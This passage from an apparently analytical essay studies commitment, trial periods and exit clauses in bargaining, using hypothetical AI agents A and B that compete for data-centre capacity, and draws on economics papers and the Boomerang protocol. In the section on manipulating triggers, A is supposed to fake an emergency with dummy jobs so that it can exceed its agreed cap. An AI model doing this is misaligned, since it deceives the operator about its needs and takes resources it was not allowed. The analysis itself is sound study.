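However, the rule faces counterexamples as a general requirement of rationality. *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) gives two that have the same form but call for opposite revisions. In the first, a guest hears singing in the shower and thinks it equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, the only tenant the guest knows of. The guest then realizes that there may be another tenant. The landlord and Bob should stay equally likely, so the chance that the singer is a tenant rises above one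 half. In the second, someone expects a fair coin to show either heads or a lion, then discovers that some coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. Heads should stay at one half, so some of the lion's probability must move to Stonehenge.

A could face either case. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to concede or hold out, and patience is the only reason A can think of for holding out. Then A discovers that B might hold out on principle, and gives that 20%. If the even chance came from B's record in past disputes, conceding stays at 50% and patience drops to 30%, as with the coin. If A had split the probability evenly between the possibilities it knew of, conceding and patience might each drop to 40%, as with the singer. A's old probabilities are the same in both cases, so A can't tell from them alone which revision to make. A would also need a record of where they came from.

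Mahtani's own explanation is that people have attitudes towards things they have never consciously considered. A first-time visitor to what looks like shared housing would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while an old friend of the household would be astonished. These dispositions, along with the probabilities the guest had in mind, help determine how the guest should revise.

Steele and Stefánsson object that a new possibility can change how likely old ones are relative to each other. Someone sees their partner enter a friend's house on an evening when the partner was supposedly working late, and suspects an affair. Another friend suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. An affair now looks less likely relative to an innocent friendship, although the person had already considered both. Similarly, if B rejects a 60–40 split, A may conclude that B is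 greedy. If A then discovered a second respectable standard of fairness, under which the split should be even, greed would become less likely relative to fair-mindedness.

A defender could say that awareness first grows with all the ratios intact, and that ordinary learning then changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this division artificial, because nothing new happens between the two steps for the agent to learn from. It is more natural when an observation prompts the discovery. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) models such cases and shows that an agent can obey reverse Bayesianism even though its final beliefs appear to violate it, because those beliefs also reflect conventional updating. Alice's case is of this kind, since the dare both introduces the crazy type and is strong evidence for it. The open-minded rule requires her to take the new type into account but ignore the dare as evidence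 for it.

Pettigrew applies six arguments for the usual rule of learning to awareness growth, with differing results. Two place no constraint on the new probabilities. Two more require only that the old probabilities be an average of those the agent might adopt after its various possible discoveries. This rules out almost nothing, since a bizarre response to one discovery is acceptable if an equally bizarre response to another balances it. The last two require the agent to keep its old probabilities after a refinement but require nothing after an expansion like Alice's.

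Even the stricter arguments apply only while the agent still accepts its old probabilities as a guide. Pettigrew observes that people tend to stop accepting them when they realise they would have started from different ones had they known of the new possibility. An open-minded agent asks almost the same question. But Pettigrew is describing when people abandon their priors, and argues that no norm determines when they should. Two reasonable versions of Alice could therefore arrive at 5% and 20%, and only one would swerve.

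### What the designers have to specify

If A's published code specifies only that A is open-minded, B can't work out whether A will yield to a lock, because that depends on whether A would assign a prior probability of more or less than one third to an immovable opponent. A revision rule is therefore only as definite as the rule for setting new priors, and the credibility of a commitment that A may revise depends on what B expects A to do after a discovery.

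The simplest definite rule is to give every known type the same weight. Macé and colleagues use this rule in an example they admit is unrealistic, where Alice gives the normal and crazy types a probability of one half each and swerves. The result depends on how she counts the types. If she distinguishes ten kinds of normal predictor, the crazy type gets 1/11 and she dares. If an opponent then points out a second kind of crazy predictor, the total for crazy types rises to 2/12 and she swerves. If she published such a rule, opponents could easily work out which types to invent. Macé and colleagues suggest that Alice might instead ask what evolutionary processes produce opponents and what strategies those processes favour. This approach is harder to manipulate, but B would find her answer much harder to predict.

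A could instead set aside some probability at the start for "something I haven't thought of" and draw the prior for any later discovery from that reserve. Philosophers disagree about whether such a catch-all makes sense. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can grasp "none of the above" without access to the full set of possibilities. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends catch-alls and argues that ordinary Bayesianism handles awareness growth well. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to agents that anticipate discovering things they can't yet imagine.

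A's designers could adopt a reserve as a practical limit without settling the philosophical question. With a reserve of 5%, B could invent any number of new opponents without bringing their combined prior near one third, and B could verify this in A's code. But A would deadlock with a truly immovable B, just as a closed-minded agent would. With a reserve of 40%, A would yield once it had assigned most of the reserve to immovable types. By setting the size of the reserve, the designers would in effect choose in advance how much exploitation to tolerate in exchange for fewer deadlocks.

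They would also have to make the rule consistent with what A expects of itself. Steele and Stefánsson argue that hardly any general constraints apply to awareness growth itself, but that rationality strictly limits how an agent can expect to respond to growth it anticipates. Such a limit might resemble Pettigrew's averaging condition. If every discovery A could make would lower its estimate of how likely B is to concede, that estimate should already be lower.

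Logical discoveries are even harder to handle. A might study B's code and, in the same step, both think of the possibility that B will lock in 60% regardless and prove that B will do so. To apply the open-minded rule, A must then work out what probability it should have given this possibility before it had the proof. Macé and colleagues leave open how to set such priors.

For less exotic discoveries, the designers can know of possibilities that A has never considered. For example, they could mention an immovable opponent to a test copy of A, see what prior it adopts, and correct the method before A commits to anything. B may still think of something that neither A nor its designers did.

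## Trial periods before a commitment becomes binding

A's designers can't foresee everything that might make its demand a mistake, but they can have A publish the demand and then allow a trial period in which A can withdraw it before it binds. During that period, B could point out that it needs at least 45%, or A could notice that B has also published a demand for 60%. A trial doesn't protect against later changes, such as a fall in A's workload a year later. It also delays whatever A hoped to gain, because B has little reason to give way to a demand that A may still withdraw.

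A right to withdraw during a trial period would, by itself, only postpone the commitment race. If agents could end their trials early and make their commitments binding, each would hurry to do so first. If an agent could prove during the trial that it would never withdraw, both agents would hurry to prove it. The Boomerang protocol is a proposed way to prevent these later races. In its version of Chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window gets one chance to catch it as it flies back.

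### The rules of the protocol

The agents need a shared registry for their commitments, such as the public ledger Ethereum or a powerful international body. The registry has to establish exactly when an agent published each commitment. Committing there must also be easier, cheaper or more credible than committing elsewhere. Three rules then apply:

1. Every commitment starts to bind a fixed time after publication, and nobody can shorten the delay. This removes any race to finish the trial.
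2. Before the delay ends, the agent submits a final decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, in a form that nobody else can read, and reveals it afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early may cancel the commitment. This stops an agent from frightening its rival into withdrawing by proving that it will stand firm.
3. A final decision may depend on another agent's final decision only if the other agent's trial ends first. The later committer can therefore choose "I withdraw if you don't", but the earlier one can't. This gives two agents with identical demands different roles.

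To hide its decision, the agent adds some random characters to it and submits a hash of the result. A hash is a short code that anyone can compute from a text but that doesn't let anyone recover the text. Without the random characters, a rival could compute the hash of each of the few likely decisions and see which one matched. When the agent reveals the decision and the random characters, the registry computes the hash again and rejects the commitment if the two hashes don't match.

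The timing of a hash can hint at the decision it hides. An agent that submits its hash moments after publishing has probably decided not to withdraw, and this could start another race. The proposal's suggested remedy is to accept hashes only after part of the trial has passed.

### Alice and Bob with a second chance

The protocol's example uses harsher payoffs than the earlier game of Chicken. If Alice and Bob both dare, each gets −100. A driver who dares while the other swerves gets 10, and a driver who swerves into a shrubbery gets −20. The drivers have three minutes before they would collide, and the trial period is one minute.

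| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | Alice publishes a commitment to dare, which will bind at 1:01. |
| 0:02 | Bob hasn't seen this and publishes the same commitment, which will bind at 1:02. |
| 0:53 | Bob submits a hidden decision to withdraw if Alice keeps her commitment. |
| 0:55 | Alice submits a hidden decision to keep it. |
| 1:04 | Bob reveals his decision. |
| 1:07 | Alice reveals hers. Her commitment binds, Bob's lapses, and Bob swerves. |

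Without the trial, both would have crashed. Alice can't see Bob's decision when she makes her own. If she keeps her commitment, his conditional decision gets him −20 instead of −100, and if she withdraws and swerves, he dares alone and gets 10. No other decision gets him more in either case, so Alice can still expect him to choose the conditional one and has no reason to withdraw.

Bob could have promised in advance to swerve if he came second, but he would have needed to know which commitments count as coming first. That is easy to tell in Chicken but much harder for Kokotajlo's two AI systems with their different definitions of bullying. Under the protocol, agents can check the commitments that others have actually published for conflicts before any of them become binding.

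The result is still poor for Bob, and it rests on choices both drivers made in a second or two. They would do better if both stopped and Bob paid Alice something. But Alice would have to withdraw first, and the third rule doesn't let her decision depend on what Bob decides later. A fourth rule therefore lets a later committer make an earlier decision depend on his own, though the earlier committer can refuse.

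In the second version of the example, Bob offers at 0:37 to stop, declare Alice the tougher driver and pay her 1 if she withdraws her commitment to dare. His offer has its own one-minute trial, and he lets her decision depend on whether he goes through with it. At 0:55 she submits a decision to withdraw if he does. Bob submits his decision to go through with the offer at 1:31 and reveals it at 1:39. Both cars stop, and Alice gets 11 while Bob gets −1. Backing out would have cost Bob 19, because Alice's commitment would then have stood.

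In the example, Bob's decision from 0:53 withdraws his commitment to dare on the condition that Alice keeps hers. When she withdraws hers, his stays in force, so he is bound both to dare and to stop. To fix this, Bob should withdraw his first commitment unconditionally.

Alice's right to refuse protects her position as first committer, since someone whose decision can't depend on yours is harder to pressure. But it also lets her haggle. Stopping saves them 20 in total, and Bob's offer gives her only 1 of that. She might refuse and wait for a better offer until Bob has no time left to make one. The proposal would therefore set a deadline for offers and a minimum wait before refusals, so that both sides know which offer is final.

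For A and B, the fourth rule could matter more than the first three. If A published first, it gets 60% under the ordering and B gets 40%, which is too little for B to run its service. B can then offer to pay A for another five points, and A can withdraw its original demand without the risk of losing the points and not getting paid.

### Ways around the protocol

The protocol works by forbidding the commitments an aggressive agent most wants to make, but the agent can make them outside the registry. To discourage this, the proposal relies on a network effect, in which everyone uses the registry because everyone else does, and perhaps on penalties for committing elsewhere. Participants would have to share the burden of punishing offenders, and they could identify a forbidden smart contract much more easily than a boast on which an agent has staked its reputation. The rules would also be easier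 to adopt before anyone knows who will be strong enough to do without them.

The company that runs the data centre is better placed than a public ledger to require trials, because it controls what A and B are competing for. It could refuse to enforce any lock that hasn't gone through a trial. But it couldn't stop B's operator from handing the negotiation to a successor system trained never to accept less than 60%.

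A second way around this is to use a proxy. Alice announces that she will not withdraw, then gives a trusted third party the private key that lets it act for her. The proxy adds the random characters, computes the hash and submits it. If the proxy keeps the random characters secret, nobody can prove what Alice decided, so nobody can cancel her commitment. But if it is known to follow instructions, Bob still has good reason to believe her. The proposal offers no solution to this, which is a serious gap because the second rule prevents intimidation only while decisions are really uncertain.

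Bob may also dare even though he came second, to teach future opponents to yield to him. In the data centre, B loses 40 points by holding out against an A that won't yield. If the resulting reputation later gets B 60% instead of 40% in other disputes of the same size, three such disputes gain it 60 points, more than it lost. Anonymity would remove this incentive, but honest agents would lose their reputations too. Giving new identities only to ruthless agents wouldn't work either, because a new identity would then be a sign of ruthlessness.

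### Does a right to withdraw invite higher demands?

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, raises a more basic objection in a footnote to its April 2026 research agenda. Suppose each of two AIs could demand 60% unless it verified that the other had made an incompatible commitment. This might avoid deadlock, but each may expect the other to exploit its willingness to back down by demanding more. Both may therefore prefer demands they can't withdraw.

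The protocol's ordering rule resolves half of this objection. If A publishes first, its final decision can't depend on B's, so B gains nothing by responding with a high demand. But B remains exposed, because A can expect B to withdraw. The rule also doesn't limit how much A can demand. If A demands 90%, B still does better by accepting 10% than by refusing and getting nothing.

Suppose A and B are equally likely to publish first. If both demand 60%, each gets 50% on average. If A raises its demand to 90% while B stays at 60%, A gets 90% when it is first and 40% when it is second, for an average of 65%. B has the same incentive, so both should keep raising their demands towards the whole data centre. The capacity stays in use, which is better than a permanent deadlock, but an agent that publishes a few milliseconds before the other may get nearly all of it.

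B could deter this by sometimes refusing to withdraw, often enough to make greedy demands unprofitable, as in the earlier proposal for rejecting unfair offers. But the threat works only if A knows about it beforehand. To prevent intimidation, the protocol restricts what agents can prove about their final decisions, which also makes greedy demands harder to deter.

### When backing down has a price

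Withdrawal under the protocol carries no penalty until the trial ends and is impossible afterwards. Economists have mostly studied commitments between these extremes. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) gave the first formal model. Two bargainers announce their demands at the same time, before they know the penalty they would face for backing down. If the demands clash, each privately learns its own penalty and then either holds firm or accepts what the other has offered. Rational bargainers may end up with nothing, because each hopes to discover that it can't back down while the other can. If high penalties are unlikely, every equilibrium includes some risk of this outcome.

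*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) finds a similar result when both sides learn both costs of backing down before deciding whether to do so. Suppose A and B each have a 30% chance of being unable to back down, and can otherwise back down freely. B demands half. If A also demands half, it gets 50%. If A instead demands almost everything, it gets that in the 21% of cases where only A is stuck, and nothing in the 9% where both are. In the other 70%, A can still accept the half that B has left for it. A then averages about 56%, which is more than it gets by demanding half, so the even split isn't stable. The larger demand is better for A whenever each side's chance of being stuck is below one half.

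Moderate costs can reverse this. Suppose the cost of backing down can be anything from zero to more than the whole prize, and both sides observe it almost exactly. If A won't back down from demanding 60%, B gives in if doing so costs less than the remaining 40%. If A demands 90%, B gives in only if the cost is below 10%. A greedier demand therefore makes B more likely to stand firm. With costs like these, Dutta finds that disagreement disappears if both sides face the same cost. It also disappears if their costs are independent and high values are at least as likely as under a uniform distribution, and then an even split can be an equilibrium. The Boomerang protocol doesn't discourage greedy demands in this way, because free withdrawal lets B give in to 90% as easily as to 60%.

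Unreliable commitments are a poor substitute for costly ones. In the 2008 model by Ellingsen and Miettinen, each attempt to commit succeeds with a fixed probability q. A's demand only matters when B's attempt fails, and A then does best if it has asked for everything. The same is true for B, so both demand everything and end in conflict with probability q². With q at 90%, they would deadlock 81% of the time and get 9.5% each on average, assuming an even split when both attempts fail. Dutta attributes the difference between the two models to the odds of success, which in the 2008 model don't depend on how much a side demands.

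*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* studies groups whose members can declare a minimum share they will accept, which may or may not bind them when they vote. If everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium that wastes part of the gains, whereas every equilibrium is efficient under any majority rule. A data centre with three users might therefore avoid deadlock by letting any two of them approve a division, since those two could leave out a third who had committed to an extreme demand.

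In Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2014 model, commitments decay at random, and an agent whose commitment has decayed can make a new one. Both sides begin with incompatible demands and wait, then agree when one commitment decays. This is similar to A and B giving their locks random end dates. Faster decay makes the final terms more equal, probably because an agent who is free to concede will not give up much if the other side's commitment is also expected to decay soon. Patient agents and agents with longer-lasting commitments get larger shares on average.

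### Commitments that harden gradually

A registry could charge a withdrawal fee that rises throughout the trial, instead of allowing free withdrawal until a set moment and none afterward. Caruana and Einav (2008) analyze this arrangement in *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*. Two players announce what they intend to do on a fixed future date. They can change their announcements as often as they like, but the fee for each change rises over time, and just before the date it is too high for any change to be worthwhile. Only the final announcements determine the players' payoffs, minus any fees they have paid.

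With two players who have two options each, the model almost always has a single equilibrium, which doesn't depend on who moves first or exactly when the players can move. If neither player wants a clash to last, the winner is the one that can first credibly stick to its position. That is the player with less to gain from giving way, because the rising fee outweighs its gain sooner. The other player foresees this and gives way immediately, before the fee has grown.

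Suppose A and B both want 60% of the capacity, and the fee for withdrawing a demand rises by one point a day. During a deadlock, A could get the equivalent of 10% of the capacity elsewhere, while B would get nothing. Giving way and taking the remaining 40% would then gain A 30 points and B 40, before the fee. After day 30, the fee would exceed A's gain but not yet B's. B therefore settles for 40% at the start, even if it published its demand first.

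The fee also puts the agent with the larger demand at a disadvantage. Suppose neither agent has an alternative to a deal, and A demands 90% while B demands 60%. B would gain only 10 points by giving way and A would gain 40, so B will no longer give way from day 10 and A has to withdraw. The more A demands, the less B loses by resisting. The fee answers the Center on Long-Term Risk's objection better than the protocol's ordering rule does, although it favours whichever agent suffers least from a deadlock. If the two agents are identical and make the same demand, the order of moves matters again.

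Some fees may still be wasted. In an example from Caruana and Einav, an established firm prepares for a price war to keep a competitor out. In some cases the firm keeps preparing until the competitor can no longer afford to change its mind, and then pays to cancel the preparations.

### Revisions at random moments

A trial could also let agents revise their plans only at unpredictable times. *Revision Games* (Kamada and Kandori, 2020) models players who prepare actions, observe what the others have prepared, and get random chances to revise until a deadline. Only the last prepared actions count. This can let players cooperate even in a game they play only once.

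In *Cooperation in Revision Games and Some Applications*, Kamada and Kandori (2019) analyze a case in which two players each decide how much to give the other. The recipient gains the amount given and the giver loses its square, so both do best if each gives 0.5. But each would rather give nothing, whatever the other does. Suppose both players get chances to revise at the same time, once a week on average, and if either departs from the plan, both prepare zero at every later chance. The best such plan is to prepare 0.5 until a week before the deadline, then an amount that falls in a straight line to zero at the deadline.

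A player who cheats near the deadline may escape punishment because there may be no further chance to revise. The temptation to cheat must therefore shrink as the deadline approaches, which the players achieve by giving smaller gifts. On average, they achieve about 74% of what full cooperation would bring. If the giver's loss were proportional to the gift, the temptation would shrink too slowly and they would never give anything. A and B could use such a plan for mutual restraint only if they could adjust their usage in small steps and lost very little from the first steps. Kamada and Kandori (2018), in *Revision Games Part I*, calculate that firms choosing how much to produce could also use this mechanism to achieve 97% of full collusion.

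Chicken works differently, because the players disagree about which outcome is best. *Asynchronicity and coordination in common and opposing interest games* (Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues, 2014) studies such conflicts when players get their chances to revise at different times. If the trial is long enough, one player almost always gets its preferred outcome. When the players are otherwise equal, the player with fewer chances to revise gets its way.

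Suppose A can revise its demand once a month on average and B four times a month. Both have prepared demands for 60%. If A leaves its demand in place, B will probably get the next chance to avoid the deadlock. By Calcagno and colleagues' formula, A can risk holding firm until about 8 days before the deadline, but B only until about 15 days before. B therefore gives way at its first opportunity. A could exploit this by making itself slow to respond, much as Schelling's bargainer gains from being unable to receive messages.

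This tactic works only if each side can see what the other has prepared. Under the Boomerang protocol, tentative demands are public but final decisions are hidden, so A can't pressure B by appearing unable to change its decision in time. The same secrecy also prevents the gradual restraint in Kamada and Kandori's model, because neither agent could check that the other still planned to cooperate.

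## Exit at a price, on a trigger or with notice

Once a trial period is over, A needs another way out of a commitment that no longer suits it. A contract can release A if A pays a penalty, if a stated event occurs, or some months after A gives notice. How much such an exit weakens the commitment's credibility depends on whether B can provoke it and whether anyone can check that A is entitled to it.

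### Paying to leave

In this example, a seller gains 4 from a deal and a buyer gains 5. If the seller backs out, the buyer can still get 2 elsewhere, so the buyer loses 3. The seller may later receive a better offer from someone else. The table shows what the seller does under three penalties and the two sides' total gain in each case. The penalty itself only moves money between them.

| Penalty for leaving | Outside offer worth 6 | Outside offer worth 12 |
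|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leaves, total 8 | Leaves, total 14 |
| 3 | Stays, total 9 | Leaves, total 14 |
| 10 | Stays, total 9 | Stays, total 9 |

A penalty of 3 gives the best total in both cases because it equals the buyer's loss. With no penalty, the seller leaves for an offer of 6, which gains the seller 2 and costs the buyer 3. With a penalty of 10, the seller turns down an offer of 12 that would have raised the total by 5. They could still negotiate a cheaper release, since the seller gains 8 by leaving and the buyer should accept anything above 3, but they might fail to agree.

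*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposed exits of this kind for software agents that negotiate on behalf of different owners. Each contract has a price and two penalties, one for each side, and either agent can leave at any time by paying its own penalty to the other. Sandholm and Lesser think it is impractical to instead list every event that changes the terms. The owners don't know everything that could happen, there are too many combinations of events, and an agent that alone can see an event may lie about it. Penalties avoid these problems because an agent can leave without giving a reason.

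Exit penalties are harder to handle when both sides may want to leave. Suppose the buyer in the example can also leave, for a penalty of 4, and the seller has an outside offer worth 8. If the seller leaves, it nets 5 after its own penalty, one more than the deal brings. But if it waits and the buyer leaves, it collects the buyer's 4 and still takes the offer, for a total of 12. If the seller has to declare its decision first, waiting is better whenever the chance that the buyer will leave is above one in eight. If both declare at once, the threshold is one in five when neither pays a penalty if both leave, and one in four when each has to pay the other. The buyer reasons in the same way, so both may stay in the deal even though each would pay its penalty to get out.

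Despite this, Sandholm and Lesser show that paid exits can make deals possible that a binding contract can't. In their main example, a buyer needs a job done and expects to find another supplier at a price between 0 and 100, with every price equally likely. The seller expects a rival offer between 0 and 110, also with equal likelihood. On average, the buyer expects to pay 50 elsewhere and the seller expects to be offered 55, so no binding price suits both.

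Now suppose they agree on a price of 52.5, with a penalty for leaving of 30 for the buyer and 20 for the seller, and the seller has to decide first. The buyer leaves if it finds a price below 22.5, which has a 22.5% chance. A seller who ignored that chance would leave for any offer above 72.5. A strategic seller leaves only for more than 87, because if it stays and the buyer leaves, it collects 30. The seller therefore passes up some good offers, but on average the buyer still pays 45.8 instead of 50, and the seller earns 61.7 instead of 55. The contract gives them a fallback when both alternatives turn out badly, and each side can still take an exceptionally good one.

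Sandholm and Lesser also prove more generally that, for any binding contract, some contract with paid exits is better for both sides if the possible offers have limits and there is some chance that the buyer will find a price below the seller's average alternative, or that the seller will find one above the buyer's. In the proof, only one side has a real chance to leave, which removes the waiting game, and that side's penalty equals the other's expected loss, as with the penalty of 3 above. Setting both penalties very high recreates a binding contract, so a well-designed contract with paid exits is never worse than a binding one. But the agents' combined payoff can fall far short of the best possible in hindsight, because high penalties can keep them in a deal that is no longer worth keeping.

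Paid exits can also fail if the party left behind loses its alternatives. Suppose a seller must turn down a firm offer to sign with a buyer, and would have little left if the buyer then walked away. If what the seller has left is worth less than the average price the buyer pays elsewhere when it leaves, exits destroy value on average, and no penalty can improve on a binding contract.

Some of the paper's practical advice resembles the rules for trial periods. Each agent wants to announce its decision last, so that if the other announces it is leaving, it can deny wanting to leave too and collect the penalty. Sandholm and Lesser therefore have the agents exchange encrypted decisions before either sends the key. They also suggest penalties that rise over time, so that agents don't keep leaving and re-signing the same deal. Mitsubishi had already used such contracts in an electronic market for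 recycling construction waste in Japan.

A penalty that compensates the other side suits an agreement but not a threat. Suppose A locks in a demand for 60%, with the right to back down for a penalty worth 30 points of capacity, and B also locks in 60%. Backing down gains A the remaining 40 points, so A does it and nets 10 after the penalty. If the penalty goes to B, B ends up with the equivalent of 90%, which rewards B for causing the clash. Schelling's house buyer avoided this by making his bet with a third party. Even then, A will hold to its demand against a B that won't back down only if the penalty is above 40 points, and a penalty that high also keeps A from correcting smaller mistakes.

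### Overriding a rule at a cost

The same tension appears in monetary policy. A government that can set inflation freely is tempted to create a surprise burst of it to raise employment. People come to expect this, so inflation ends up higher without the extra jobs. One remedy is to appoint a central banker who cares more about inflation than the government does, but such a banker does too little when a severe shock hits the economy.

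In a 1992 model by the economist Susanne Lohmann, the government can overrule the central banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. According to *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, the central bank in this model responds proportionately more to large disturbances than to small ones.

A simplified version shows why. After a shock of size x, the government wants a response of x, but the banker prefers x/2. The government's loss is the square of the gap between x and the actual response, or 4 if it overrules the banker, so it tolerates a gap of up to 2. For shocks up to 4, the banker can respond with x/2. For larger shocks, it responds with x − 2, which is just enough to avoid being overruled. A shock of 2 gets a response of 1, while a shock of 10 gets 8 instead of 5. The government never has to use its power, and nobody has to define an emergency in advance.

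A's operator could keep a similar power over A's lock. But shocks in Lohmann's model come from outside, whereas B might create one to get the lock overridden. If the penalty for overriding is 25 points, B only has to hold out, since deadlock leaves A 40 points worse off than giving way. If the penalty is 50 points, B's tactic fails, but the operator also won't override the lock when a shrinking workload means that keeping it loses 30 points. The penalty sets how large a loss must be before the operator overrides, whether the loss comes from bad luck or from B's pressure.

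### Release when someone has checked

A contract that releases A only after a specified event can make that distinction if someone checks whether the event happened. *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) studies this problem with a principal who sets the rules and an agent who knows more but always wants to go further than the principal would like. The principal can limit what the agent may do and can pay to verify what the agent knows. If verification is cheap enough, the best arrangement is a cap with an escape clause. The agent either chooses freely below the cap or asks for verification and gets what the facts justify.

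Suppose the company that runs the data centre lets A use up to 60% of it without having to give a reason. The company would like to give A exactly what it needs. A always wants 10 percentage points more than that, and dislikes falling short of the amount it wants as much as exceeding it by the same margin.

- If A needs 45%, it takes 55%, and nobody checks.
- If A needs 58%, it would like 68%. The cap leaves it 8 points short of that, while an audit would leave it 10 points short, so it accepts the cap.
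- If A needs 70%, it would like 80%. The cap leaves it 20 points short and an audit only 10, so it asks for the audit and gets 70%.

A therefore asks for an audit only when it needs more than 60%. The audit discourages frivolous requests because it removes the padding that A could keep by staying below the cap.

When audits cost more, the best design may require verification only for intermediate actions, according to an earlier version of the paper, Halac and Yared's *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*. A could take a small share or a very large one without a check, but would have to justify anything in between. This can work because an agent with a moderate need doesn't want the very large share. But if the principal can't commit to inefficient measures, the cap with an escape clause is best however much verification costs.

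*How to Starve the Beast* (Martin, 2019) models governments that tend to overspend and finds that limits on spending, revenue or deficits keep most of their benefits even with escape clauses for bad times. But a crisis can also end restraint altogether. In *A Theory of Fiscal Responsibility and Irresponsibility* (Halac and Yared, 2025), successive governments switch between a responsible regime and an irresponsible one during crises, when the need to spend is greatest. An escape clause for A and B should therefore state when the old limits apply again, or a week of heavy demand could end an agreement meant to last for years.

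### Manipulating the trigger

An agent can falsely report the event that releases it from a commitment, or cause that event itself. Suppose A has promised to use at most 50% of capacity unless its queue exceeds 1,000 jobs, in which case it may use 60%. A can fill the queue with dummy jobs. If it gains 10 points from the extra capacity and loses 2 by creating the dummy jobs, faking an emergency earns it 8 points. Now suppose the company inspects a share p of these claims, refuses the false ones and fines A 30 points for each. Faking then earns A 10(1 − p) − 30p − 2, or 8 − 40p, so inspecting slightly more than one claim in five is enough to deter it. But once A stops faking, the inspections find nothing, so the company is tempted to drop them to save money, and A can start faking again as soon as it notices.

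B can manipulate triggers as well. If A's lock opens whenever the data centre has been idle for a month, B can keep it idle by refusing every offer. If the lock opens when A's costs double, B may be able to bid up the price of something A needs.

The safest triggers are events that neither agent can influence and both can observe, such as the outdoor temperature or the wholesale price of electricity. But these are poor indicators of A's own workload, which matters most to A. Wage contracts tied to consumer prices have the same weakness. A more relevant trigger is usually easier to manipulate, because the agent it concerns also controls it.

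### Terms that depend on how things turn out

An event can also determine how long a commitment lasts. Some economists recommend this for toll roads and similar projects, which a private firm builds, runs for some years and then hands over. They would extend the contract when revenue is poor, so that the firm can recover its investment and has less reason to demand new terms.

Danau and Vinella (2013), in *From fixed to state-dependent duration in public-private contracts*, reach the opposite conclusion when either side may break the contract. In their model, the firm can make low running costs more likely by building carefully, but nobody else can observe how carefully it builds. The government therefore encourages care by paying more if costs turn out low. The firm is then tempted to break the contract when costs are high, because it earns little, and the government is tempted to break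 it when costs are low, because it owes a lot.

The government could keep the firm from leaving by requiring it to invest more of its own money in the project, but the government would then have more to seize by ending the contract early. If the government loses little from a break-up, a single fixed term may not be able to keep both parties in the contract. A term that is longer in the good state and shorter in the bad state can do so, as long as the yearly payments change to preserve the firm's incentives. The extra years occur only in the good state, so the contract doesn't also have to keep a struggling firm from leaving during them.

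Contract length also affects whether the firm reports its costs honestly, because only the firm sees them. Offering a long contract when costs are high gives a firm with low costs a reason to claim that they are high. Danau and Vinella find that a fixed term would do just as well if both sides could be trusted to keep the contract. So if A hires B to build and run a cooling system, a contract that runs longer if costs turn out to be low is worthwhile mainly when A could cheaply remove B.

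### Hold-up and the value of notice

Easy exit can also discourage the parties from investing in their arrangement. Suppose B supplies A with a data-cleaning service and could spend 10 on adapting it to A's files. This would lower B's costs by 12 and be worth another 4 to A, but it would be useless for any other customer. Once B has spent the money, A can threaten to leave unless B lowers its price, which economists call hold-up. If A has all the bargaining power, B loses the whole saving. Even if they split the benefits of 16 evenly, B gets only 8 after spending 10. B foresees this and doesn't adapt the service, so the parties lose a net gain of 6.

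A binding contract with a fixed price would protect B, but it might tie A to B long after a better supplier appeared. Guriev and Kvasov (2005), in *Contracting on Time*, look for a contract that avoids both problems. In their model, a seller continually makes small investments that lower its own costs and improve the service. The buyer has all the bargaining power. At a random moment a better alternative appears, and from then on the two are better off parting. A court can check deliveries, payments and dates, but not how much the seller has invested.

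The right contract length is the one at which the seller keeps as much from an investment as both sides together can expect to gain from it. Suppose the relationship will last 20 months on average, and each unit that an investment saves the seller is worth another 0.3 to the buyer. Leaving aside discounting and wear, an investment that saves the seller 1 a month creates 1.3 a month for both sides together, or 26 over the expected 20 months. Under a fixed-term contract, the seller keeps only its own saving of 1 a month until the contract ends, so it invests the right amount if the contract has 26 months to run. If the buyer leaves earlier, it has to buy the seller out of the remaining months, so the seller still receives the value of its savings for those months.

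This works only on the day the parties sign. A month later the contract has 25 months left, and the seller invests too little. The parties can fix this by constantly replacing the contract with a new 26-month one, which makes sense only if renegotiation costs nothing.

An open-ended contract with a notice period achieves the same result without the constant renewals. The seller can always expect another 20 months of business before the better alternative appears, plus the notice period. Six months' notice brings the total to 26. In general, if λ is the monthly chance of a better alternative and R is the buyer's extra benefit for each unit the seller saves, the right lengths are

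T = (1 + R)/λ for the fixed term, and τ = R/λ for the notice period.

They differ by 1/λ, the expected length of the relationship. The open-ended contract is also renegotiation-proof until the alternative appears, meaning the parties never both prefer to replace it.

A fixed exit fee wouldn't give B the same reward for adapting its service. If the contract let A leave for a fee of 60, B would get the 60 whether or not it had adapted. With six months' notice, B can insist on selling at the agreed price for six more months. If B has cut its costs by 10 a month, that right is worth 60 more to it, so its compensation rises with its investment even though no court can measure the investment. In the model, the notice period doesn't delay the exit, because A pays B for the value of those six months and leaves at once. If the two can't agree on that payment, A has to stay for six months with a supplier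 it no longer wants.

If the notice period is too long, the seller invests too much because it ignores the chance that the relationship will end soon. The right length also depends on who has the bargaining power. If the seller gets half of any gain from renegotiation, the right notice period in the example rises from 6 months to about 17. The seller then shares in the gain from parting, which shrinks as its own service improves, so it needs more protection to keep investing. If the buyer can keep the improvements after leaving, 12 months are enough.

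Sometimes no notice period, however long, can fully reward an investment. If discounting and wear total 2% a month, for example, an investment worth three times as much to the buyer as to the seller would lose value too fast. Notice is also a poor way to encourage quality if the seller can cut its costs separately, because B would then do so and A would see little improvement.

Real contracts broadly match these predictions. Guriev and Kvasov cite contracts for petroleum coke and aluminium that run for 8 to 20 years but can be ended with 6 months' to 2 years' notice. They also cite a study of 277 coal contracts, in which the parties chose longer terms when relationship-specific investments mattered more. This fits the model, though other theories also predict longer contracts in such cases.

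A notice period can also support a bargaining threat. At a discount rate of 10% a month, B should concede to A's demand for 60% if A must give 2.3 months' notice to withdraw it. Unlike the time left on a fixed term, the notice period doesn't shrink, so a newcomer faces the same minimum wait whenever it arrives.

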